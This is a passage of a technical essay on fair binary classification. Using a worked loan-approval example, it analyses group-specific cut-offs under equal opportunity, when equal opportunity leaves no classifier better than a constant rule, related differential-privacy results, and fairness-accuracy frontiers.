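| TPR in group 1 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Repayers accepted | 440 | 360 | 480 |
| Defaulters accepted | 160 | 140 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Menon and Williamson instead express the loss as the distance between q and the cut-off, averaged over everyone, with unchanged decisions counted as zero. For plain accuracy, each changed decision adds |2q − 1| to the total loss. That is 0.6 for both 1-high and 0-low, since their success probabilities are equally far from one half. The second route loses twice as much accuracy because it changes twice as many decisions. Repayers are so scarce in 0-low that the lender has to accept 200 people to find 40 who repay.

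The route that loses less accuracy takes loans away from 80 people who would have repaid, without benefiting anyone in group 0. A lender who considered only accuracy would choose it. A later section covers whether a lender should accept that.

Lowering the higher rate doesn't always lose less accuracy than raising the lower one. Suppose that applicants in 0-low had q = 0.45 instead of 0.2. The Bayes classifier would still refuse them, but they would now include 135 repayers, so its gap would grow to 0.418. Raising group 0's rate would reduce accuracy by only about 0.057 per unit of gap closed. The lender could close the gap by accepting 237 of the 300 applicants in 0-low, and its accuracy would fall from 0.665 to 0.641.

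### The best cut-off for each group

In the loan example, the repair that loses the least accuracy changes decisions in only one group, because the applicants come in a few large blocks and the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed stays constant until a block runs out. If success probabilities are spread out, this loss rate starts at zero, for applicants just above or below one half, and rises as the lender changes decisions for applicants further from one half. The lender then loses the least accuracy by adjusting both groups. If the next small step lost more accuracy in one group than in the other, the lender could do less in the first and more in the second, and keep the same gap with a smaller loss. At the optimum, the loss rates in the two groups are therefore equal.

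Call this common price λ, and suppose that group 1 has the higher rate. Then the applicants right at each group's cut-off satisfy

p₁ × (2 − 1/q) = λ in group 1, and p₀ × (1/q − 2) = λ in group 0.

Solving for q gives the two cut-offs from the previous section, which fit into one formula:

cut-off in group a = 1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ/pₐ).

The factor 2a − 1 is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so the cut-off rises in one group and falls in the other. At λ = 0.27, the formula gives the loan example's cut-offs of 0.8 and about 0.29.

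Two groups of equal size illustrate how much accuracy a lender can preserve by adjusting both. In group 0, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group 1, the number of applicants at each value of q is proportional to q, so high values are more common than low ones. The Bayes classifier has a true positive rate of 0.75 in group 0 and 0.875 in group 1.

| Adjustment | Cut-off in group 0 | Cut-off in group 1 | Gap | Accuracy |
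|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| Group 1 only | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.740 |
| Group 0 only | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.739 |
| Both, with λ = 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.745 |

Adjusting both groups lowers accuracy about half as much as adjusting either one alone. The total loss is only half a percentage point because many applicants have q near one half.

Because the formula divides λ by pₐ, a group with few repayers gets a larger change in its cut-off. Suppose that p₀ is 0.02, p₁ is 0.4 and λ is 0.02. Group 0's cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.33, while group 1's rises only to 0.51. Changing a minority's rate affects overall accuracy less because the group has few members, so most of the adjustment happens there. If the minority had the higher rate instead, the same λ would raise its cut-off to 1, and the criterion would allow practically everyone in it to be refused a loan.

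### Where the formula comes from

Hardt and colleagues didn't give a formula for the cut-offs. The earliest version among the papers discussed here is Menon and Williamson's, from 2017. They add a penalty for unfairness to the cost of mistakes and minimise the sum separately for each kind of applicant, for any relative cost of the two mistakes. If c is the lender's usual cut-off, their result amounts to

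cut-off in group a = c / (1 − (2a − 1)t/pₐ),

where t is the price of the gap on a different scale. With c = 1/2 and t = λ/2, this is the formula above. Equal opportunity therefore multiplies the usual cut-off by a factor for each group. In the loan example the factors are 1.6 for group 1 and 0.57 for group 0.

Menon and Williamson contrast this with demographic parity, where the correction is an amount added to the usual cut-off. The corrections differ because each accepted applicant counts equally towards a group's acceptance rate, but counts towards its true positive rate in proportion to q. If the groups are the same size, changing the decision for someone with q = 0.4 narrows the gap in acceptance rates as much as changing it for someone with q = 0.6, for the same loss of accuracy. Under equal opportunity, changing the decision for the person with q = 0.6 narrows the gap in true positive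 rates more for that loss.

In Menon and Williamson's formula, the lender chooses how much weight to give the gap in true positive rates, then finds out what gap results. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) instead requires a gap of zero and gives the equation that the weight must satisfy, which sets the two true positive rates, written in terms of q, equal to each other. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues described their formula for the optimal classifier as new to the best of their knowledge. Menon and Williamson had already given the form of the cut-offs, but not the equation for the weight.

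Chzhen and colleagues also proved that the accuracy traded per unit of the gap between groups is at most 2 in absolute value. Sharma and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on soft labels, lower this limit to the larger of p₀ and p₁, which is 0.36 in the loan example. This fits the exchange rates above. The lender can always lower the higher true positive rate and lose at most pₐ in accuracy per unit, so it never has a reason to give up more. The lender usually finds the value by trial and error, so a lower limit leaves a smaller range to search.

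Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extended the result to any permitted gap and to a broad class of fairness measures. In their introduction, they credit Chzhen and colleagues with the formula for demographic parity, but the 2019 result is about equal opportunity. The paper replaces their 2022 report, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*.

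Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests. A statistician who wants to detect as many real effects as possible with a limited rate of false alarms should rank the possible observations by how much detection each adds per false alarm. Similarly, the lender wants as much accuracy as possible with a limited gap, so it ranks applicants by how much accuracy each adds per unit of gap.

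*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) builds on the same idea and derives corrections to the cut-off when people are grouped by several attributes at once, such as race and sex.

### Lotteries at the cut-off

Most of these results assume that q varies continuously, so that the share of people exactly at a cut-off is zero. Chzhen and colleagues assume this, as do Zeng and colleagues in their main theorems. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) points out that this can fail when the data are discrete. The assumption fails in the loan example, where 400 people are exactly at group 1's cut-off.

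The price alone can't tell the lender what to do with these 400 people. At λ = 0.27, the quantity that the lender minimises, error + λ × gap, is 0.32 whether it accepts all of them, three quarters of them or none:

- all: 0.26 + 0.27 × 0.222 = 0.32
- three quarters: 0.32 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.32
- none: 0.50 − 0.27 × 0.667 = 0.32

A zero gap requires the lender to approve three quarters of the 400. Without a lottery or some other way to divide them, no value of λ achieves this. At λ = 0.26 the lender behaves like the Bayes classifier, with a gap of 0.222. At λ = 0.28 it refuses everyone in group 1, and the gap jumps to −0.667. Zeng and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, stating that the lender must randomise carefully if many people can share the same cut-off value.

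The requirement doesn't say which 300 people to accept. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) makes the same point about demographic parity, where there is generally more than one best way to treat people exactly at the cut-off. Suppose 1-high consists of 200 homeowners and 200 renters, all with q = 0.8. The lender could accept each person with probability 3/4, or it could accept all the homeowners and half the renters. Both rules have the same accuracy and the same gap between the two groups, but renters would have good reason to prefer the first, which gives them a higher chance of being accepted.

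Chzhen and colleagues suggest breaking ties in practice by adding a tiny amount of noise to each estimated q. No two applicants then have quite the same score, so an ordinary cut-off can separate them. This is still in effect a lottery among tied applicants, because the noise that decides who gets the loan has nothing to do with repayment.

### Allowing some gap

A lender may accept a small gap, up to a set limit. Under Zeng and colleagues' rule, the lender uses the Bayes classifier if its gap is already within the limit. Otherwise, the lender uses the value of λ closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit. The rule works because raising λ never increases the signed gap, and moving λ away from zero in either direction never reduces the error.

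They also prove that the best achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, as Menon and Williamson had done for a related measure. So each further reduction of the same size raises the error by at least as much as the one before. In the example with smoothly spread success probabilities, halving the gap from 0.125 to 0.0625 lowers accuracy by 0.0013, about a quarter of the 0.0051 lost by closing it completely. A lender in this position loses very little accuracy by halving its gap, but should look more closely at how much it would lose by removing the last few percentage points.

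In the loan example, by contrast, accuracy falls at a constant rate of 0.27 per unit reduction in the gap, all the way from the Bayes classifier to a zero gap. Whether the lender can use lotteries matters much more there. The next table gives the best accuracy for several limits on the gap, in either direction.

| Largest gap allowed | Best accuracy with lotteries | Best accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
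| 0 | 0.680 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.707 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.721 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.740 | 0.74 |

Without lotteries, a lender that allows a gap of 0.10 can do no better than accept everyone. With a limit of 0.15, it can accept everyone except 1-low, which barely improves accuracy. It can use the Bayes classifier only once the limit reaches 0.222, and accuracy then jumps by 18 percentage points. The jumps would be smaller in a population with many small types.

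The lender does not need a new model of repayment to change the limit. Menon and Williamson point out that it can keep its estimates of q and move only the cut-offs. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the same kind of group cut-offs, written in terms of log-odds, so a user can adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after training.

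## When does equal opportunity leave no classifier better than a constant rule?

In most of the examples so far, a lender that closed the gap still gained accuracy from reading the forms. For some data sources it gains none, because although some classifiers are more accurate than both constant rules, none of them has a gap of zero. This is called total conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity.

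The simplest cases are the previous section's pairs of groups with a single success probability each. The true positive rate is then the share of the group that the lender accepts, so a gap of zero means accepting the same share of both groups. If the groups are the same size, with q = 0.01 in one and q = 0.99 in the other, every classifier that does this is right exactly half the time, while the Bayes classifier is right 99% of the time. Equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by 49 percentage points even though group membership almost determines the outcome, whereas Pinzón and colleagues associate total conflict especially with highly probabilistic sources.

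### Earlier results that assumed privacy

Researchers first met this problem while studying privacy. Cummings, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness*, considered learners, which are procedures that turn a dataset of past cases into a classifier. They required the learner to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much its output can reveal about any one person in the data. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of classifiers,

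P(the learner returns a classifier in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(the learner returns a classifier in S, given D′).

*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) summarises a result by Cummings and colleagues that no classifier can satisfy both ε-differential privacy and equal opportunity and be more accurate than a constant one. With ε = 0.1, this kind of privacy means that changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

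The requirements clash because any classifier that the learner might return for one dataset is one that it might return for every dataset of the same size. Changing one record at a time turns any such dataset into any other, and each change shrinks the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability never reaches zero. If the learner must satisfy equal opportunity on whatever data it receives, each of these classifiers has to satisfy it on all of those datasets. Only classifiers that give everyone the same chance of acceptance can do that. Any other classifier gives different chances of acceptance to some form in group 0 and some form in group 1, so it fails on a dataset where the repayers in each group all submitted that group's form.

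Agarwal's 2020 thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, extended the result to approximate fairness. Allowing a small gap doesn't help much, probably because a classifier that accepts one of the two forms and refuses the other has a gap of 1, the largest possible, on the dataset above. According to Pinzón and colleagues, Agarwal also found an apparent error in the 2019 proof but confirmed that the statement is correct.

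The argument requires the strict form of differential privacy. A weaker form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, so an output can be possible on one dataset and impossible on another. Jagielski and colleagues designed two algorithms that combine this weaker form with equalized odds, and *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* points out that these algorithms don't contradict the earlier result.

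These results concern learners that must handle any dataset. Pinzón and colleagues dropped the privacy requirement and gave the lender full knowledge of the data source. Equal opportunity can still leave no classifier more accurate than a constant rule, but only for some sources, and not if a small gap between the groups' true positive rates is allowed. With that allowance, the lender can use the Bayes classifier with a small probability and the better constant rule the rest of the time, which is slightly more accurate than using the constant rule alone.

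### The impossibility theorem

Pinzón and colleagues proved that total conflict can arise with almost any set of at least two possible feature values, from a single yes-or-no answer to a list of real numbers. For each such set, they construct a data source in which every feature value occurs in both groups and with both outcomes, yet no classifier with a gap of zero is more accurate than a constant rule. So total conflict can arise even when the two groups share feature values and those values don't settle the outcome.

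The proof divides the applicants into three blocks. Two sets of feature values split group 0 into blocks 1 and 2, and all of group 1 is block 3. Everyone in a block has the same success probability. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the blocks' shares of all applicants and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for their success probabilities. The authors look for values that satisfy four conditions:

- accepting everyone is more accurate than refusing everyone
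- q₁ is below one half, while q₂ and q₃ are above it
- q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1
- w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ < w₃q₁

With three blocks, the possible classifiers fill a three-dimensional box, and those with zero gap form a flat slice through it that contains both constant rules. Suppose the lender accepts a fixed share of block 1. Accepting people in blocks 2 and 3 improves accuracy, so the lender's best choice is to accept all of block 2 and as much of block 3 as a zero gap allows. As the share of block 1 varies, these best choices form a straight line. At one end, the lender accepts everyone. At the other, it refuses block 1, accepts block 2, and accepts just enough of block 3 to equalise the true positive rates. Accuracy is linear along this line, so one of the two ends is best.

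Going from the first end to the second, the lender gains w₁(1 − 2q₁) in accuracy by refusing block 1. This lowers group 0's true positive rate by w₁q₁/(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂), so the lender has to refuse the same fraction of block 3, which costs that fraction of w₃(2q₃ − 1). The cost exceeds the gain when

(1 − 2q₁)(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂) < (2q₃ − 1)w₃q₁.

The last two conditions on the list guarantee this. The third makes 1 − 2q₁ no larger than 2q₃ − 1, and the fourth makes the remaining factor on the left smaller than the one on the right.

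Pinzón and colleagues then give a random procedure that always finds suitable values. In one of its outputs, block 1 has 13.1% of the applicants and q = 0.274, block 2 has 9.6% and q = 0.858, and block 3 has 77.2% and q = 0.891. The Bayes classifier has an accuracy of about 87% and a gap of 0.30. If the gap must be zero, the lender can do no better than accept everyone, which has an accuracy of about 81%.

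The conference version of the paper compares this with Corbett-Davies and Goel's (2018) analysis of COMPAS, which found that requiring equal and low false positive rates forces almost random decisions for black defendants. But in the theorem's sources, the decisions become uninformative for both groups. The theorem also covers equalized odds, because that criterion includes equal opportunity and so allows the lender even fewer classifiers.

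### An example with four types

In the three-block proof, the features carry no information about repayment within group 1. Pinzón and colleagues also give an example with a single two-valued feature that is informative about repayment in both groups. The table shows this example scaled to 800 applicants.

| Group | Feature | Applicants | q | Repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.45 | 135 |
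| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.80 | 160 |

Of the 800 applicants, 520 repay, so accepting everyone has an accuracy of 0.65. The Bayes classifier refuses only the 300 applicants with q = 0.45. This avoids 165 defaulters but turns away 135 repayers, and the net gain of 30 correct decisions raises accuracy to 0.6875. However, the lender accepts 75 of the 210 repayers in group 0 and all 310 in group 1, so the gap is 0.643.

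Suppose the lender tries to keep part of that gain with a gap of zero. It refuses 140 of the 300, of whom 63 would have repaid and 77 would have defaulted, and so gains 14 correct decisions. Group 0's true positive rate falls by 0.3. To match this, the lender must refuse 93 repayers in group 1. It loses the fewest correct decisions by refusing 124 of the applicants with q = 0.75, of whom 31 would have defaulted, but this still loses 62. Overall, the lender makes 48 more mistakes than if it had accepted everyone. Refusing fewer or more of the 300 also gives a net loss, and the best accuracy with a gap of zero is 0.65.

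On the plot of gap against error, the rule that accepts everyone is now on the polygon's edge, and the frontier runs from that rule to the Bayes classifier. The lender gains little at first, since allowing a gap of 0.1 raises accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.656.

### An exact test

In 2021, Pinzón and colleagues left for future work a complete account of when total conflict occurs. Their 2024 journal version characterises when equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy are compatible. An exact test also follows from the exchange rates in the previous section.

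Suppose that accepting everyone is the better constant rule. Both true positive rates are then 1, and any other classifier with a gap of zero lowers both by the same amount. If the lender lowers group a's rate by refusing people with success probability q, accuracy changes by pₐ(1/q − 2) per unit, where pₐ is again the share of all applicants who are in group a and repay. This is a gain if q is below one half and a loss if it is above. It is largest for the people with the lowest q in the group, so write mₐ for that lowest value. Equal opportunity allows something better than accepting everyone exactly when

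p₀(1/m₀ − 2) + p₁(1/m₁ − 2) > 0.

This test covers only small changes to the constant rule, in which the lender refuses a few of the weakest applicants in each group. If no small change with a gap of zero improves accuracy, no large one does either, because accuracy is linear and the classifiers with a gap of zero form a convex set. Suppose some classifier with a gap of zero were more accurate than accepting everyone. The lender could use it 1% of the time and accept everyone otherwise. This mixture would also have a gap of zero, and it would have 1% of the improvement in accuracy. Any improvement therefore implies a smaller one close to the constant rule, which the test would detect.

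In the example with four types, p₀ is 210/800 = 0.2625 and p₁ is 310/800 = 0.3875. The lowest success probabilities are 0.45 and 0.75. The test gives 0.058 for group 0 and −0.258 for group 1, a total of −0.2, so the lender can do no better than accept everyone. In the loan example, the total is 0.54 + 0.18 = 0.72, and the lender can reach an accuracy of 0.68 with a gap of zero, compared with 0.54 for accepting everyone. For the three blocks of the theorem, the test reduces to the inequality in the proof.

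The group cut-offs given by Sharma and colleagues lead to the same test. If some weight λ puts each group's cut-off at or below that group's lowest success probability, then accepting everyone minimises error + λ × gap, and no classifier with a gap of zero can have a lower error. In the example with four types, any λ between 0.058 and 0.258 works. At λ = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.42 in group 0 and 0.57 in group 1, and every applicant meets them.

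If refusing everyone is the better constant rule, the lender looks for improvements by accepting the strongest applicants in each group. With Mₐ for the highest q in group a, a better classifier with a gap of zero exists exactly when

p₀(2 − 1/M₀) + p₁(2 − 1/M₁) > 0.

When accepting everyone is more accurate than refusing everyone, even a handful of very bad risks can rule out total conflict if their group has enough repayers. This is because, for a given number of repayers, the group's term grows without limit as its lowest q falls towards 0. If 10% of applicants are in group 0, all with q = 0.01, and the rest are in group 1 with q = 0.99, there are too few repayers in group 0. The test gives 0.098 − 0.882, so accepting everyone is still the best the lender can do. When refusing everyone is more accurate, very good risks may not be enough to rule out total conflict, because 2 − 1/M is never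 more than 1. Suppose each group has 500 people. Everyone in group 0 has q = 0.1, as do 400 people in group 1, and the other 100 are certain to repay. The test gives −0.40 for group 0 and 0.14 for group 1, so the lender's most accurate option under equal opportunity is to refuse all 1,000 applicants, including the 100 who are certain to repay.

A lender applying the test to real data can only estimate q. Errors tend to spread the estimates out, so a group's lowest estimate will often be below the true minimum and its highest above the true maximum. So the test will probably miss some cases of total conflict.

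### Where total conflict can occur

Without any fairness requirement, a lender can improve on accepting everyone only by refusing someone with q below one half, and on refusing everyone only by accepting someone with q above one half. Pinzón and colleagues show that some classifier is more accurate than both constant rules exactly when some people have q above one half and others have q below it. One step in their proof wrongly infers that if no such classifier exists, everyone must have the same q. In a source where some people have q = 0.6 and the rest have q = 0.8, accepting everyone is optimal even though q varies. The result still holds, because the average of |q − 1/2| equals the distance of the average q from one half only when no two people have q on opposite sides of one half.

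They also show that total conflict cannot occur if each group has some people with q below one half and some with q above it. Their proof starts from the better constant rule, improves the decisions for a few people in one group, and restores equal opportunity by improving a few decisions in the other. They consider this condition not very restrictive and suggest it as a minimal assumption for research on equal opportunity.

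The exact test shows that half of this condition is enough. If accepting everyone is the better constant rule, both terms are positive when both groups have people below one half, whether or not both also have people above it. If refusing everyone is better, both groups need people above one half. The following table covers the first case.

| Groups with someone below one half | Best accuracy with a gap of zero |
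|---|---|
| Neither | same as accepting everyone, which is already optimal |
| One | depends on the exact test |
| Both | higher than accepting everyone |

Total conflict is therefore possible only in the middle row, but it isn't certain there. In the first section's example with equal base rates, everyone in one group has q = 0.6, while the other group is split between q = 1 and q = 0.2. If the groups are the same size, the test gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. The lender gains more accuracy by refusing the people with q = 0.2 than it loses by also refusing some people with q = 0.6.

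### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both mistakes have counted equally. Now let s be the cut-off that a lender without a fairness requirement would use, which is 0.75 if accepting a defaulter costs three times as much as refusing a repayer. We can scale the costs so that accepting a defaulter costs s and refusing a repayer costs 1 − s. Refusing someone instead of accepting them then saves s(1 − q) and costs (1 − s)q, a net saving of s − q. Dividing by q gives the saving per repayer refused, and the two tests become

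p₀(s/m₀ − 1) + p₁(s/m₁ − 1) > 0 if accepting everyone is the cheaper constant rule, and

p₀(1 − s/M₀) + p₁(1 − s/M₁) > 0 if refusing everyone is cheaper.

Accepting everyone is cheaper when P(Y=1) is above s. With s = 1/2, these are the earlier tests divided by two.

Solving each inequality for s gives a range. Equal opportunity leaves the lender something better than a constant rule exactly when s lies strictly between

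P(Y=1) / (p₀/m₀ + p₁/m₁) and P(Y=1) / (p₀/M₀ + p₁/M₁).

The lower limit is a harmonic mean of the two groups' lowest success probabilities, weighted by the number of repayers in each group. The upper limit is the same weighted mean of their highest success probabilities. Without equal opportunity, the range extends from the lowest q of any applicant to the highest.

| Data source | Cut-offs at which some classifier beats both constant rules | Cut-offs at which one with zero gap does |
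|---|---|---|
| Four types, 800 applicants | 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Loan example | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.72 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the four-type source is inside the wider range but outside the narrower one, so it has total conflict. The conflict disappears at a cut-off of 0.6, where accepting a defaulter costs 1.5 times as much as refusing a repayer.

The loan example, by contrast, has no total conflict when the mistakes count equally, but it does have one for the lender with a cut-off of 0.75. For this lender, only the 400 people in 1-high, with q = 0.8, are worth accepting. Suppose it aims for a true positive rate of one half in both groups. In group 1 it accepts 225 people from 1-high, of whom 180 repay and 45 default. If each repayer counts as plus one and each defaulter as minus three, the lender gains 45. In group 0, it reaches the same rate with the smallest loss by accepting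 150 people from 0-high, of whom 90 repay and 60 default, and it loses 90. The combined result is a loss of 45, so the lender is better off refusing all 1,000 applicants.

The narrower range starts above the wider range whenever the groups' lowest success probabilities differ and neither is 0. It ends below the wider range whenever their highest success probabilities differ. Most sources will therefore have total conflict at some cut-offs, although the band of such cut-offs may be thin.

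### Does total conflict require an unfair data source?

Pinzón and colleagues ask whether total conflict occurs only when the data source is unfair in some sense. If so, they write, this would be a further argument for equal opportunity. A lender's total loss of accuracy could then be a sign that something is wrong in the population or the data.

Total conflict can occur even when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose the only feature is a credit rating, and people with low, medium and high ratings have success probabilities of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75. The groups are the same size. Half of group 0 has a low rating and half has a high one, while everyone in group 1 has a medium rating. Both base rates are therefore 0.6, and the test gives 0.067 − 0.1 = −0.033. The Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 0.625, but a lender that keeps the gap at zero can't exceed 0.6, the accuracy of approving everyone.

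Fairness can also mean that people with the same features have the same success probability whatever their group. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) assumes this under the name "Reliable Y", which is meant to express that the outcome itself is free of bias. The source with credit ratings satisfies this assumption because q depends only on the rating, so total conflict can occur without unfairness in this sense either.

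However, the source satisfies the assumption only because no rating occurs in both groups. If every feature value occurs in both groups, as in the impossibility theorem, and q depends only on the features, then both groups have the same lowest and highest q. The two terms of the test then always have the same sign, so total conflict is impossible at any cut-off. In the theorem's setting, then, the answer to the authors' question is yes under this meaning of unfairness. Their four-type example is consistent with this because q differs between groups for the same feature value. Applicants with feature value 0 have q = 0.45 in group 0 and q = 0.75 in group 1.

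I would not put much weight on that yes.

Suppose that in each thousand people in group 1, ten have a low rating and ten have a high one. Total conflict disappears, because the lender can now refuse ten people with low ratings in each group. But the lender's accuracy rises only from 0.600 to 0.601, compared with about 0.626 for the Bayes classifier. A difference in q between people with the same features is also weak evidence of injustice, since it may only mean that the form leaves out something relevant, such as savings.

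In every case of total conflict, one of the two terms in the test must be negative, so there must be a group in which everyone is on the same side of the cut-off. The Bayes classifier can give everyone in that group the same answer without losing accuracy, and it improves on the constant rule only through its decisions in the other group. This may reflect an injustice, for instance if the lender records informative features for only one group, but it may equally be because the group's members are all fairly good risks.

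Whether a group falls on one side of the cut-off also depends on the lender's costs. The loan example has total conflict at a cut-off of 0.75 and none at 0.5, though the applicants, their features and their chances of repaying are the same. If fairness is a property of the data source alone, it can't change with the cost of a default, so total conflict is not a reliable sign that the source is unfair.

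## How does the information a classifier may use change what is feasible?

Total conflict depends on what the lender records as well as on its costs. Because q depends on the features the lender can see, recording different facts about the same people changes the feasible region.

Discarding information can shrink the region but never enlarge it. A lender with a detailed form can imitate one with a cruder form by giving the same acceptance probability to all applicants who would give the same answers on the cruder form. Every pair of error and gap that is possible with the cruder form is therefore possible with the detailed one. Adding noise to a feature can't enlarge the region either, because a lender with the original feature could add the noise itself.

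On the plot of gap against error, each type of applicant contributes an arrow, and merging two types replaces their arrows with the sum. In the loan example, the arrows for 1-low and 1-high add up to an arrow that goes 0.22 to the left and 1 up. The lender can still follow all or part of this arrow, but it can no longer accept one type without the other. Merging two types in the same group leaves the feasible region unchanged only if they have the same q.

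### Less information about the same 1,000 people

The next table shows what happens as the lender becomes less able to tell "low" types from "high" types. If it can't tell them apart within a group, everyone in that group has the same q, which is 0.72 for group 1 and 0.36 for group 0.

| What the lender knows | Bayes accuracy | Gap of the Bayes classifier | Best accuracy with zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
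| Group, and low or high in both groups | 0.74 | 0.222 | 0.68 |
| Group, and low or high in group 0 only | 0.72 | 0.333 | 0.647 |
| Group, and low or high in group 1 only | 0.70 | 0.889 | 0.576 |
| Group only | 0.68 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

When the lender knows only group membership, equal opportunity and accuracy are in total conflict, since 0.54 is the trivial accuracy. In the same population, they are not in total conflict once the lender can also tell low from high in either group.

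Both accuracy columns fall or stay level as information is lost, but the difference between them can grow or shrink. Equal opportunity doesn't lower accuracy when the lender knows nothing, lowers it by 0.14 when the lender knows only the group, and lowers it by 0.06 with the full form. If the form settled every outcome, the reduction would again be zero. So when a lender starts to collect data, the conflict between equal opportunity and accuracy may grow before it shrinks.

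The third row resembles a common situation, in which a lender has thin records on one group. Group 0 still contains all 200 strong applicants, but the lender can't identify them, so the Bayes classifier refuses the whole group.

Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity improves incentives, because a lender that predicts badly for a disadvantaged group then bears the cost itself and can reduce it by predicting better. The table supports this. Learning who is low and who is high in group 0 raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74 for an unconstrained lender, and from 0.576 to 0.68 for one that must keep the gap at zero. But the incentive isn't always there. In the previous section's example with 800 applicants, using the only feature raises an unconstrained lender's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.6875. It doesn't raise accuracy under equal opportunity, so a lender under that constraint has no reason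 to collect it.

### A frontier drawn from the two groups' errors

Liang and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2026) give the most general account of how inputs shape the trade-off. They plot one group's error rate against the other's and measure unfairness by the difference between the two. The feasible set contains every pair of error rates that some classifier can attain with the given inputs.

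One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the difference between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates. Whether a designer wants to minimise the average error, the error of the worse-off group, or the difference between the two errors, the best choice is on the frontier.

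The frontier's shape depends on the most accurate classifier for group 0 and the most accurate classifier for group 1. Inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other group under its own best classifier. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both classifiers.

With balanced inputs, the frontier runs between the two groups' best points, and one group's error falls only if the other's rises. With skewed inputs, the frontier continues to the point where the two groups' errors are as close as possible. Along this extra part, the gap between the errors shrinks only because predictions get worse for one or both groups and better for neither. According to the published abstract, making predictions worse for both groups to increase fairness "is justified if and only if inputs are ...". "Justified" here means only that some designer with preferences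 of this general kind would choose it. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should have such preferences.

Suppose the loan form records whether an applicant is low or high, but not the applicant's group. Accepting the high applicants and refusing the low ones minimises the error in both groups, at 0.28 in group 0 and 0.24 in group 1. These inputs are skewed towards group 1. If the lender refuses one in ten of the high applicants at random, the error rises to 0.288 in both groups, which is the lowest equal error any feasible classifier can achieve.

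Balanced inputs arise when a feature means different things in different groups. One of Liang and colleagues' examples is a change of address, which might signal a new job for people with high incomes and an eviction for people with low incomes. Suppose half of each group moved recently. In group 1, movers have q = 0.8 and the others 0.2, while in group 0, movers have q = 0.2 and the others 0.8. A lender that sees only who moved can have errors of 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, 0.5 in both, or something in between. It can't lower one group's error without raising the other's, and fairness could not justify a plan that raised both.

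### Equal error rates are not equal true positive rates

Equality of error rates counts accepted defaulters as well as refused repayers, so it can require very different decisions from equal opportunity. When the lender in the loan example knows each applicant's group, it can set the two groups' error rates independently, so the feasible set is a rectangle. The Bayes classifier has error rates of 0.28 and 0.24, and the lender can equalise them by making only 20 more mistakes in group 1.

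| Change to the Bayes classifier | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.222 | 0.74 |
| Accept all 100 of 1-low | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.333 | 0.72 |
| Refuse 33 of 1-high | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.148 | 0.72 |
| Refuse 100 of 1-high | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.68 |

In the second row, lending to more people in the group that was already ahead equalises the errors but widens the opportunity gap. In the last row, the opportunity gap is closed, but group 1 has the higher error rate.

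Some of the theory still carries over. The feasible set of Liang and colleagues, like the region of error and gap, is a convex polygon because the errors are linear in the acceptance probabilities. They also allow the weight on a mistake to differ between groups. If refusing a repayer has weight 1/P(Y=1 | group) and accepting a defaulter has weight zero, a group's average loss is one minus its true positive rate. Their formula for false positives omits the corresponding weight, so it gives the share of all group members who are wrongly accepted, rather than the share of defaulters who are accepted.

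This loss can't measure accuracy, because a classifier that accepted everyone would then count as perfect. Equal opportunity therefore needs separate measures of accuracy and fairness. An appendix to the 2023 draft covers this case for any measure of unfairness that is linear in the acceptance probabilities, as the opportunity gap is. The main theorem still holds under a new definition of balance. Inputs are balanced if the fairest classifiers, or the most accurate of them, are on the ordinary accuracy frontier, where neither group's error can fall without the other's rising.

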